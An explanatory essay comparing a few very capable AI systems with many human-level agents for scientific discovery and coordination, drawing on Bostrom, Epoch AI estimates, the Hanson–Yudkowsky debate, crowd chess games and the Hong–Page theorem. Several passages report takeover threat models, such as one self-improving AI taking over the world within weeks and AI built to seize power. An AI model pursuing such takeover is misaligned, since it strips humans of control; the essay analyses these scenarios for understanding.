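# A few very capable AI systems or many human-level agents: which would do more for discovery and coordination

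## What is being compared

Developers can use artificial intelligence (AI) to add to the world's supply of thinking by building systems that think better than any person, or by running very large numbers of systems that each work about as well as a skilled person. Concentrated machine intelligence means that most AI capability lies in a few systems, each much more capable than a skilled person. Distributed machine intelligence means that most of it lies in many agents that work separately or together, each about as capable as a skilled person.

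The comparison is partly about science, where progress might depend on rare insight or on the number of people trying. It is also about large-scale coordination, the kind of work that governments, markets and big companies do, and about whether a digital mind (one that runs on computers rather than in a brain) could lead a large organisation well. Economists and historians have long asked similar questions about people, but a digital mind can be much faster than a person, and its owner can copy it.

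### Models, instances and agents

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. It turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Language models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. An instance is one running copy of a model, and thousands can run at once with the same weights. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a typical example. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. Agents can also work in large groups. One attempt on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used 10,000 agents.

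Both options run on computing power, or "compute", the amount of arithmetic that a stock of chips can do. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or convert different chips into an equivalent number of one well-known chip, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses the second method in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

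Training a leading model costs far more than copying it. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives typical figures of tens of thousands of chips to train a model and a few dozen to run one instance. Each additional instance needs chips and electricity but no more training, whereas every new physicist has to be educated from the beginning. A developer can spread the cost of training over every copy, and can therefore spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

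Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated how many workers OpenAI could run using GPT-5, then its leading model. From the company's chips and traffic, Epoch estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through roughly 240,000 tokens, so division gives about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, far more than the person would use by the same measure. On that basis the figure falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch combined the two methods and settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

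Models and chips have both advanced since then, but there is still no reliable way to convert machine work into human work, which is why the interval was so wide. Epoch's count also covers only the tasks that the model could do at all. A model described as "about as capable as a skilled person" may be far better than a professional at one part of a job and useless at the next.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

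In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. He divided it into three forms, and most later discussion uses the same division.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of a software emulation of a human brain that runs at ten thousand times the normal rate. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but a dropped teacup would seem to it to take hours to fall. This slowness of the outside world matters for science because a fast thinker still has to wait for cell cultures to grow and for people to answer their mail.

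A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Under the definition in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the whole must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. No company meets that standard today, but companies can do things that no individual could. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, an article for newcomers to AI risk, gives the example of designing every part of a smartphone. A firm can do this because the work divides into pieces that one person can handle. Adding staff doesn't help with a job that can't be divided this way, such as writing an operating system in a minute.

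The third form is quality superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. AISafety.info gives the example of ten thousand average physicists who set out together to invent general relativity, and argues that they would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. This is a thought experiment, not evidence. A commenter on the article distinguishes minds that merely work in parallel from minds whose work is organised, and sees no reason why human-level minds, if organised cleverly enough, could not reach the depth of a greater one. Neither side has a trial to support its view. Much of the disagreement between concentrated and distributed machine intelligence is about whether such organisation could make up for the limits of individual minds.

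Speed and numbers are easier to compare. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. A group needs a task that can be divided, spends effort on communication, and cannot finish any single piece of work as quickly. So a fast mind ought to be able to do whatever a comparable group can. The guide notes a possible exception, which is that people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but adds that one fast system could try varied approaches one after another. It leaves open whether a single system would actually vary its approach or just repeat the same one.

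Bostrom also distinguished what each form can do directly from what it can do eventually. The forms suit different tasks, but each could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. If he is right, concentrated and distributed machine intelligence could eventually achieve the same things, and the comparison is about how soon they would do so and what resources they would need.

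### Capability, number and control

Debates about AI often conflate three variables: how capable each system is, how many run at once, and how many independent aims or owners direct them. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The underlying model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and runs as millions of instances. This definition combines quality, speed and number, so if such a country cured a disease, nobody could tell from the cure which of the three had been necessary.

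The definition does not specify who has control. Amodei's copies may work on unrelated tasks or all together, and he asks separately what the country intends and who might have built it to seize power. A blog post by Beren from the same month is almost entirely about this third variable. It describes a range from a singleton, one AI that controls everything, through a small number of AIs competing in a rough balance, to a "fully diluted" world of very many AIs that trade or struggle with one another. Beren notes that game theory can describe a handful of rivals, while a huge population needs the methods of economics and evolutionary theory.

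| Arrangement | Capability of each system | Number running | Independent aims or owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very strong system | Far above a skilled person | One: concentrated | One: concentrated |
| A thousand copies of one model under one owner | About a skilled person | A thousand: distributed | One: concentrated |
| A thousand copies of one model, each working for a different customer | About a skilled person | A thousand: distributed | Up to a thousand: distributed |
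| A thousand agents from many developers, with separate owners | About a skilled person | A thousand: distributed | Many: distributed |

Most of the confusion comes from the case of a thousand copies of one model under one owner. They can correctly be described as many agents, because many systems are running, or as a single actor, because their orders come from one source. A company staffed entirely by copies of one model would be an example. People who favour this arrangement tend to want the amount of work many agents can do without the disagreements among them.

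Copies of a model usually serve different customers, since a popular chatbot answers a very large number of people from a few sets of weights. The copies pursue different aims for different users, but they are liable to make the same mistakes because they share their training.

A count of owners also has to specify what they own. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the strongest, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies like these. A world with millions of agents and customers could therefore still depend on a few companies for its hardware.

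### Discovery and coordination

Discovery means finding something new and true, such as a proof, a drug that works or a law of nature. Coordination means getting many actors to work together, as when factories, shippers and shops supply a city with food. An arrangement that is good at one may not be good at the other.

If a thousand agents work on a problem, only one has to solve it, provided that someone can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*N*, or about 63% for a thousand attempts. If the agents are so alike that they all try the same thing, the chance stays at one in a thousand. If the problem needs an idea that none of them could ever have, the chance is zero however many agents there are. Depending on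 the problem, progress can be limited by the number of agents, their variety or their individual ability.

One brilliant contribution can be enough for a discovery, but coordination also depends on other people. An excellent delivery plan fails if the port never receives it or the drivers have a reason to ignore it. A very capable planner might well produce a better plan, but it would still need other people's consent and the facts that only they hold. Adding agents can make coordination harder because each new agent's actions have to fit with those of the others. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Putting all the agents under one owner removes many conflicts of aim, but information is still spread among them.

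Large groups also think slowly as groups, even when their members are quick. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as fast as any individual would, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. The delay could be much shorter for an organisation made of software, but some would remain as long as the software had to wait for people.

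A group, such as an army, can also coordinate very well in a bad cause, whereas a claim must be true to count as a discovery.

### Holding computing fixed

A fair comparison gives both sides the same total computing. Otherwise one side could do better because it has more chips, not because of how it arranges them. The simplest method is to cap the number of tokens each side may generate, called a token budget. This is fair when both sides use the same model, but it favors the larger model when they don't. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 assumes two operations per token for each parameter (each number in the weights) that the model actively uses. At that rate, a model with 300 billion active parameters needs six times as much computing per token as one with 50 billion, so with equal computing it can generate only a sixth as many tokens.

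Training also complicates the comparison, because computing used to train a better model can't be used to run more copies. *Train once, deploy many* treats output as proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is the computing used to run the model and *T* is the computing used to train it. The exponent *c* measures how much a developer can reduce the computing needed to run the model by training more. Epoch puts *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

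If *c* is exactly 1 and the total is fixed at four units, an even split between training and running gives 2 × 2, or four units of output. Spending one unit on training and three on running, which means more copies of a weaker model, gives three. Spending three on training and one on running, which means fewer copies of a stronger model, also gives three. Under this formula, neither extreme is best.

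That result deserves some suspicion because the formula assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much. This is reasonable for lines of code of a given quality but doubtful for discoveries, where the second copy may only find what the first one found. The formula therefore takes for granted much of what the two sides disagree about. Epoch also warns that the trade typically holds over a few orders of magnitude at most, beyond which extra copies no longer make up for weaker training. Within that range the trade does work, and one method Epoch lists is to let a model make many attempts and keep the one that passes a check.

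Outside experiments, the total amount of computing is rarely fixed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing in 2025 and used about half for research and training and half for serving users. A developer in that position can have both a better model and more copies, and when its systems achieve something new, it has usually gained a better model, more copies and more chips at the same time.

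## The case for a few very capable systems

The best-known early version of this case is in the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

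A large population of human-level designers might also build a better machine, as human engineers already do, but Good claimed that one machine past the threshold would be enough. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had considered several machines working together and remarked that, if they communicated closely enough, whether they were several machines or one would be a matter of definition. He still ultimately wanted only one, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. His reason concerned control and didn't depend on one machine thinking better than many.

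### Returns on thinking

Good did not work out how much better each machine would be than the last. If each improvement is much smaller than the one before, the growth in intelligence levels off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which asks how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself.

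He borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. The first man-made pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which gave Enrico Fermi time to shut it down. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons come out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and how soon it can be reinvested.

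Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. In the first, *k* is below one, because *w* units of work on self-improvement bring a gain of only log(*w*). With 1,000 units and natural logarithms, the first gain is 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the figure to 6.915, after which it hardly moves. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than one. In the second, *k* is slightly above one, and AI speeds up growth much as the world economy already grows. In the third, *k* is well above one and reinvestment is quick, because an AI can rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

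Yudkowsky expects the third. People have never used the gains from farming, science and computing to build themselves larger or faster brains, but an AI could do the equivalent. This favours a few systems because a lead would compound. A project seven days ahead when rapid growth began could finish far enough ahead to hold back its rivals. In an extreme example that Yudkowsky himself finds implausible, a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, so a competitor would have to find it within the same five seconds. If the returns are modest, though, rivals would have time to catch up, and capability would not become concentrated in this way.

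### Small differences between brains

The evidence for large returns comes mainly from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brains work rather than their size. Either way, the physical change was small compared with the difference in what the two species have done.

He also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If better thinking had soon stopped being useful to our ancestors, each improvement in the brain's efficiency would have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy. Von Neumann's brain was not visibly larger than other people's, yet his scientific output was far more than twice the average. One famous man is weak evidence, and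 studies of eminent scientists are a better guide.

Humans also outnumber chimpanzees and can talk to one another, so the Moon landing may owe more to shared knowledge than to the power of any one brain. Yudkowsky accepts that the ability to pass on knowledge may have been a threshold that a species crosses once, with smaller gains afterwards, but he argues that people may have only just crossed it. They have to explain things in words, while AIs could transfer whole skills, and he imagines "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins". This argument supports many copies at least as much as one great mind. He better supports the case for one great mind when he observes that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transmit their skills directly to each other.

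### Problems that do not divide

In some problems every part depends on the others, so changing one changes what the rest should be. Solving such a problem requires considering all of it at once. A group can do this only by exchanging messages, and a message contains much less than the thought behind it, so each recipient has to rebuild the thought before using it. If the whole problem is too large or too subtle for any member to grasp, adding members of the same ability does not help.

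Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a website explaining AI risk, applies this to companies. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have let its best player play, but it would not have played much above that person's level and would have lost to the world champion. Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* makes the same point with StarCraft, a computer strategy game. A team of fairly good players sharing one army loses to one very good player.

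Arbital concedes that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. The design of an airliner or a smartphone can be divided into parts, unlike a Go position. The case for a few very capable systems therefore depends heavily on whether science and strategy can be divided this way. Arbital likens corporate strategy to Go and suggests that companies usually plan worse than their smartest employee would, but it offers no measurements.

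Yudkowsky claims that science "scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists". He sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of researchers. He considers whether problems are getting harder, or whether discoveries have to come one after another, so that extra people have nothing useful to do. Either would hold back AIs as well. He prefers to blame human institutions: funding, bureaucracy, and old scientists who never change their minds. He admits that he has only a distant grasp of most fields and that the sociology of science isn't his subject. If institutions are at fault, a large population of well-organised agents might do much better than human scientists have, even if none of the agents is a genius.

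### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join and that chose its moves by vote. The two sides moved on alternate days, and four young players recommended moves to the voters. Over 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky compared the roughly 10^18 synapses in the team's brains, separated by "gulfs of speech and argument", with the 10^14 in Kasparov's.

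*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that the crowd playing Kasparov still had chances of a draw after 50 moves. At move 51, a weaker move narrowly beat the one that the team's regular analysts wanted, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. At move 52, the voters again passed over the analysts' choice. They made the move that lost in theory at move 54, although Kasparov did not find the win in his analysis immediately after the game. Then an email failure delayed the best-informed recommendation at move 58, and the voters chose a move that lost quickly. Much of this was a failure to act on what some of the crowd already knew. That is a real disadvantage of large groups, although a thousand copies of one model under one owner would not stuff a ballot.

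The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, reads the same game as a triumph for the crowd. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old whom Kasparov would ordinarily have beaten easily, gathered the best ideas from the forum and from stronger players into a public tree of moves and replies. The crowd played her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50. Nielsen thinks the result was a team stronger than any of its members. Kasparov could read the crowd's discussions, but the crowd could not read his. Because of this, Yudkowsky added a note saying that his evidence was substantially weakened. Kasparov also had help from human advisers and a chess program.

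A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay doubted that the crowd contributed much. Most voters followed Krush and a few grandmasters, and a day per move reduces the advantage of a champion who calculates brilliantly at the board. The commenter put Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov, and Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who helped her, about 150 below. Under the standard rating formula, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the gap, which gives 88% for a gap of 350 points and 70% for a gap of 150. The case for a few very capable systems concerns much larger gaps than these.

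Later games support the same conclusion. Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, writes that Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024, and that Magnus Carlsen drew one such game in 2002, when he was eleven, and won another in 2014. In 2025 Carlsen drew against 143,000 people, who had five coaches. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reports that 35% of them voted on move five for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and that it fell 700 votes short of being played. Carlsen said the crowd never gave him a chance after the opening.

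A well-coordinated crowd can evidently play at about the level of the best individual, but these games give no evidence that it can play far above that level, as chess programs have. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Rybka 3.0, running on 2.8 billion operations a second, was far stronger than Kasparov. Judging from ratings, a crowd without computers would have very little chance against such a program. That comparison fits the argument for a few very capable systems better than Kasparov's win does.

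### Talent and numbers

*The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, is the classic economic statement of the idea that quantity cannot replace quality. It tries to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. One reason is that several mediocre concerts do not add up to one superb one, and a patient will pay a good deal extra for a surgeon slightly more likely to save their life. The other is that recording technology lets one singer serve millions of listeners at little more cost than serving a few, so the best singer can take most of the market.

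A trained model resembles a recording because its developer can serve the same weights to everybody, so a slightly better model could take most of the users. But Rosen was explaining earnings. A singer who is 1% better and sells a hundred times as many records is still only 1% better, and a model could likewise dominate the market without being able to do anything its rivals can't. In *Substitution and superstars*, Perri (2014) also points out that Rosen's model does not require imperfect substitution, because more talented people earn disproportionately more simply by producing more. Perri builds a different model in which imperfect substitution does matter.

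A small calculation shows when many weaker workers can match a stronger one at discovery. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes the proof in 82% of attempts. At 90% per step, the success rate falls to 12%, and at 50% it is about one in a million. If the attempts are independent and anyone can recognise a finished proof, matching the worker at 99% takes about 13 workers at 90%, or about 1.8 million at 50%. If somebody can check each step as it is made, however, a worker at 50% needs only two tries per step on average, or 40 in all, and the stronger worker's large advantage disappears. It returns if a step requires an idea that the weaker workers would never have.

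### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this at length with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The institute later published the exchange as a book. Both men expected machine intelligence to transform the world. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson expected people to copy human minds onto computers cheaply, with vast effects on work and the economy, while Yudkowsky gave more weight to a single AI that could, within weeks or even hours, improve itself enough to take over the world.

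Hanson replied that most progress has come from many small improvements, which different people found in different places and others then copied or bought. He saw little reason to expect one insight into the architecture of minds to outweigh all the rest. He thought a capable mind is capable largely because it knows many things, and that no small team can gather all that knowledge. Farming and industry each made growth much faster, but no single village or factory came to dominate the world, because its neighbours learned the same methods.

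Hanson expected the same of AI. As the field matured, designs would become similar enough for their owners to trade improvements. The owner of a good idea would usually gain more by selling it widely than by hoarding it, and laggards could catch up cheaply. Even a machine as able as a person would be one contributor among billions. The world economy could still double in between a month and a year, but the growth would happen across the whole economy at once.

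Hanson also had a habit that Yudkowsky calls "clearly wise and correct". When someone attributed an ability to AIs, he asked why humans lack it, and when humans faced an obstacle, he asked why AIs would escape it. For example, people can't spend all their time on research because they have to earn a living, so why would an AI be different? Yudkowsky answers that an AI far ahead of its rivals could support itself with a small part of its computing. Hanson would then ask why other AIs had not already driven down the pay for such work.

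Whether one AI project can pull far ahead depends mainly on whether improvements spread to the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that our ancestors drew further and further ahead of chimpanzees because useful genes did not cross between the species, while China was growing faster than Australia because it could import knowledge that others had already produced. Similarly, the leading AI project would pull away if projects kept secrets and built incompatible systems, but the others could catch up if projects published and shared their work. By 2013 he had moved some way towards Hanson on this, because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their methods, but he still thought that very large returns would outweigh the effect of sharing.

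The two debated again in person in June 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a wiki page on the exchange, notes a 2014 post in which Hanson objected that "intelligence" is a name for many separate skills, and that a small team is unlikely to find a way to improve them all at once. In 2017 they disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at Go from the rules alone. Yudkowsky saw it as a simple general design outdoing centuries of human knowledge, while Hanson saw it as a success at one narrow task. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning advanced and generalised faster and earlier than the view he defended in 2008 had implied. In 2023 Hanson still argued that a sudden takeover would require several unlikely things to happen together, including a rare and enormous improvement that works across almost every task.

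One general training method has done far more than hand-collected knowledge, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But researchers published much of that method, and several companies have used it to build models of similar strength, which is closer to what Hanson described.

In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The blogger thezvi reprints Yudkowsky's response in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky called a proof the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and noted that a week earlier forecasters had expected it around 2035. He argued that the methods should carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. He compared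 the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet fit for a weapon but was produced by a process that might soon go further.

The newsletter Understanding AI says he may be right, but that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a system could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof also doesn't settle whether one project will leave the others behind. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November. That two-month lead is small under Hanson's view of AI development but could be decisive under Yudkowsky's.

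## The case for many diverse agents

Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from many small improvements made in different places. Philosophers of science make the related argument that a group whose members think differently can find things its best member would never find alone. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply this argument to AI. They object to developers building, testing and selling models one at a time, and they expect deep breakthroughs to come from diverse teams of agents rather than from a single superintelligent system.

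Proponents claim three advantages for a diverse team of agents. It searches more widely, because people with different methods get stuck in different places. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, using other tools, worked out the double helix from them. A diverse team is also slower to settle on a wrong answer, because some members keep pursuing an idea that the rest have dropped. Finally, a field needs both caution and boldness, and a team can have both at once, while a single investigator rarely can. Most experts before the Wright brothers had good evidence for doubting powered flight, and the Wrights tried it anyway.

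These examples are all successes, so they can't show how often diverse groups fail, or what a mind far more capable than Crick's would have done alone. But Singer and Garzino Demo also argue more generally that the advantages of diverse groups come from the mathematical structure of hard problems, and so apply to machines as much as to people. Much of their support for this comes from a theorem published in 2004.

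### The Hong–Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004) published the theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They describe a problem as a set of possible solutions with different values, such as engine designs with different efficiencies. A solver starts from one design, looks for better ones by its own method, and stops when it finds no improvement. In a group, each solver can start where another stopped, until nobody can improve the result. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points.

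Hong and Page prove that, for some group sizes, a group of solvers picked at random from a pool does better than an equally large group of top performers. The top performers are the best of a very large number of solvers drawn at random from the same pool, with repeats allowed. The theorem assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that none reaches the best solution from every starting point, that for any solution short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement, and that one solver has a higher average than all the others.

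*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this can happen. The example has three solvers and four designs, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100.

| Starting design | X stops at | Y stops at | Z stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

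X is the most capable solver, but a thousand copies of X still average 75 because they all get stuck at 50. X and Y together always reach 100. Starting from 25, for example, X moves to 50, Y moves to 75 and X reaches 100. Even without X, Y and Z average 81.25, more than any number of copies of X. Adding a different solver doesn't always help, however. X and Z average only 75 because Z never finds an improvement where X is stuck.

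The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because two solutions might have the same value, so a solver could move between them without improving anything. Once that case is excluded, the theorem compares a group containing every solver in the pool with copies of the single best one. Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers and a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always succeed. Ten thousand throws will pick the ablest solver well over fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver, which by assumption sometimes fails.

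Thompson adds that nobody can hire fifty people from six applicants, so the result has no bearing on recruitment. AI developers can run fifty copies of their best model, so the theorem fits them better than it fits employers, although still not very well. It assumes that a group of copies does no better than one copy, which Thompson compares to ten copies of a house-painting algorithm all painting the same wall. But ten copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question, and someone can assign each copy a different part of a task.

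### Randomness, diversity and ability

Hong and Page also ran a simulation that people often cite alongside the theorem. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths and jumped ahead by one of them whenever this led to a higher value. When steps could be up to 20 points long, there were 6,840 possible solvers. A group of the ten best reached an average value of 93.52, while a group of ten chosen at random reached 96.08.

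Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness. When she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group. Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the measure was at fault. It compares two solvers' steps position by position, so a solver with steps 1, 2, 3 counts as completely different from one with steps 3, 1, 2. Groups do better when their members have more distinct steps between them.

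Thompson's example groups support Singer. Her ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while her ten random solvers use 19. A group gets stuck only at a point higher than every other point its steps can reach, so the first group stops at the highest of 11 points and the second at the highest of 20. With random values, those points average about 91.7 for the first group and 95.2 for the second, close to the simulation's results.

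However, solvers in the same simulation can differ only slightly in ability. In one run that Hong and Page report, with steps of up to 12, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Because the values are random, a solver can't use what it finds at one point to predict the value at the next, so it can hardly develop expertise. On smoother landscapes, where nearby points have similar values, groups of the best solvers do better, although a larger pool of methods can restore the advantage of diverse groups.

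Thompson also points out that a solver that checked all 2,000 points would always find the highest, and no group of three-step solvers could beat it. The theorem excludes such a solver by assuming that no solver always succeeds, but people who favour a few very capable systems expect something like it to exist for many real problems. So the theorem can't settle the argument with them.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* defends the theorem and argues that Thompson misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. A model can be useful for showing that something is possible. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the simulations, accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but finds that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Research on real groups, reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*,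 suggests that diversity matters more when a group has to estimate a quantity, and individual ability matters more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. Much of scientific discovery involves problems of the second kind.

### When less communication helps

In 1875 two bacteriologists suggested that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. Other doctors blamed stomach acid, and both ideas had supporters until 1954, when Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial explanation, although Palmer had used a standard stain that doesn't show this bacterium well. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, went on treating ulcers with antibiotics, and the authorities fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach, and his colleague Barry Marshall later drank some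 to prove that they cause disease. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Palmer's study was careful and the doctors who believed it were behaving sensibly, but so many of them acted on it at once that their mistake was hard to correct. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a mathematical model of this kind of mistake, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains and tests it. In the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then uses the results, along with those of certain colleagues, to revise their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If everyone comes to prefer the old drug,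 nobody tests the new one any more and the mistake becomes permanent.

Suppose each doctor treats 1,000 patients in a round. The new drug should succeed about 501 times, but chance typically shifts this by about 16 in either direction. In roughly 46% of rounds, it will succeed fewer than 500 times and look worse than the old drug. If every doctor sees every result, a few bad early rounds can lead all of them to abandon the new drug. If the doctors form a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, some will probably keep using it long enough for its advantage to show. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups were slower to agree but more often right.

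The disagreement has to end eventually. Stubbornness protects a group as isolation does, because stubborn researchers don't abandon a good idea after a few bad results. But in a version of the model where researchers are both very stubborn and poorly connected, they often still disagree after 10,000 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. Poor communication helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. If the new drug works 55% of the time, for example, the chance of fewer than 500 successes in 1,000 is below one in a thousand. Misleading results are then so rare that isolation only slows researchers down.

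The owner of a large group of AI agents could decide which agents see which results, something no scientific community has ever been able to do. But thousands of agents with plenty of data are well outside the range in which Rosenstock and colleagues found that restricting communication helps. It seems more likely to help a small group of agents whose experiments are slow or expensive, such as clinical trials.

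### Collective brains

In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group, not from better individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on knowledge without having to work it out again, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond a human lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the whole system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect AI to develop in the same way, through billions of people and even more agents, and to grow "like a city".

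The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the most detailed version of this case about people. He argues that a society's technology depends less on how clever its members are than on how many of them can learn from one another, which he calls its collective brain. In a model he published in 2004, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies fall short by an average amount *α*, but they vary by an amount *β*, and occasionally someone ends up better than the original. In a population of *N* learners, average skill changes each generation by

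*β*(0.577 + ln *N*) − *α*

If *α* is 8 and *β* is 1, a population of 4,000 gains almost 0.9 units of skill per generation, while a population of 1,000 loses about 0.5. A group that is too small gradually loses the ability to do difficult things, however intelligent its members are.

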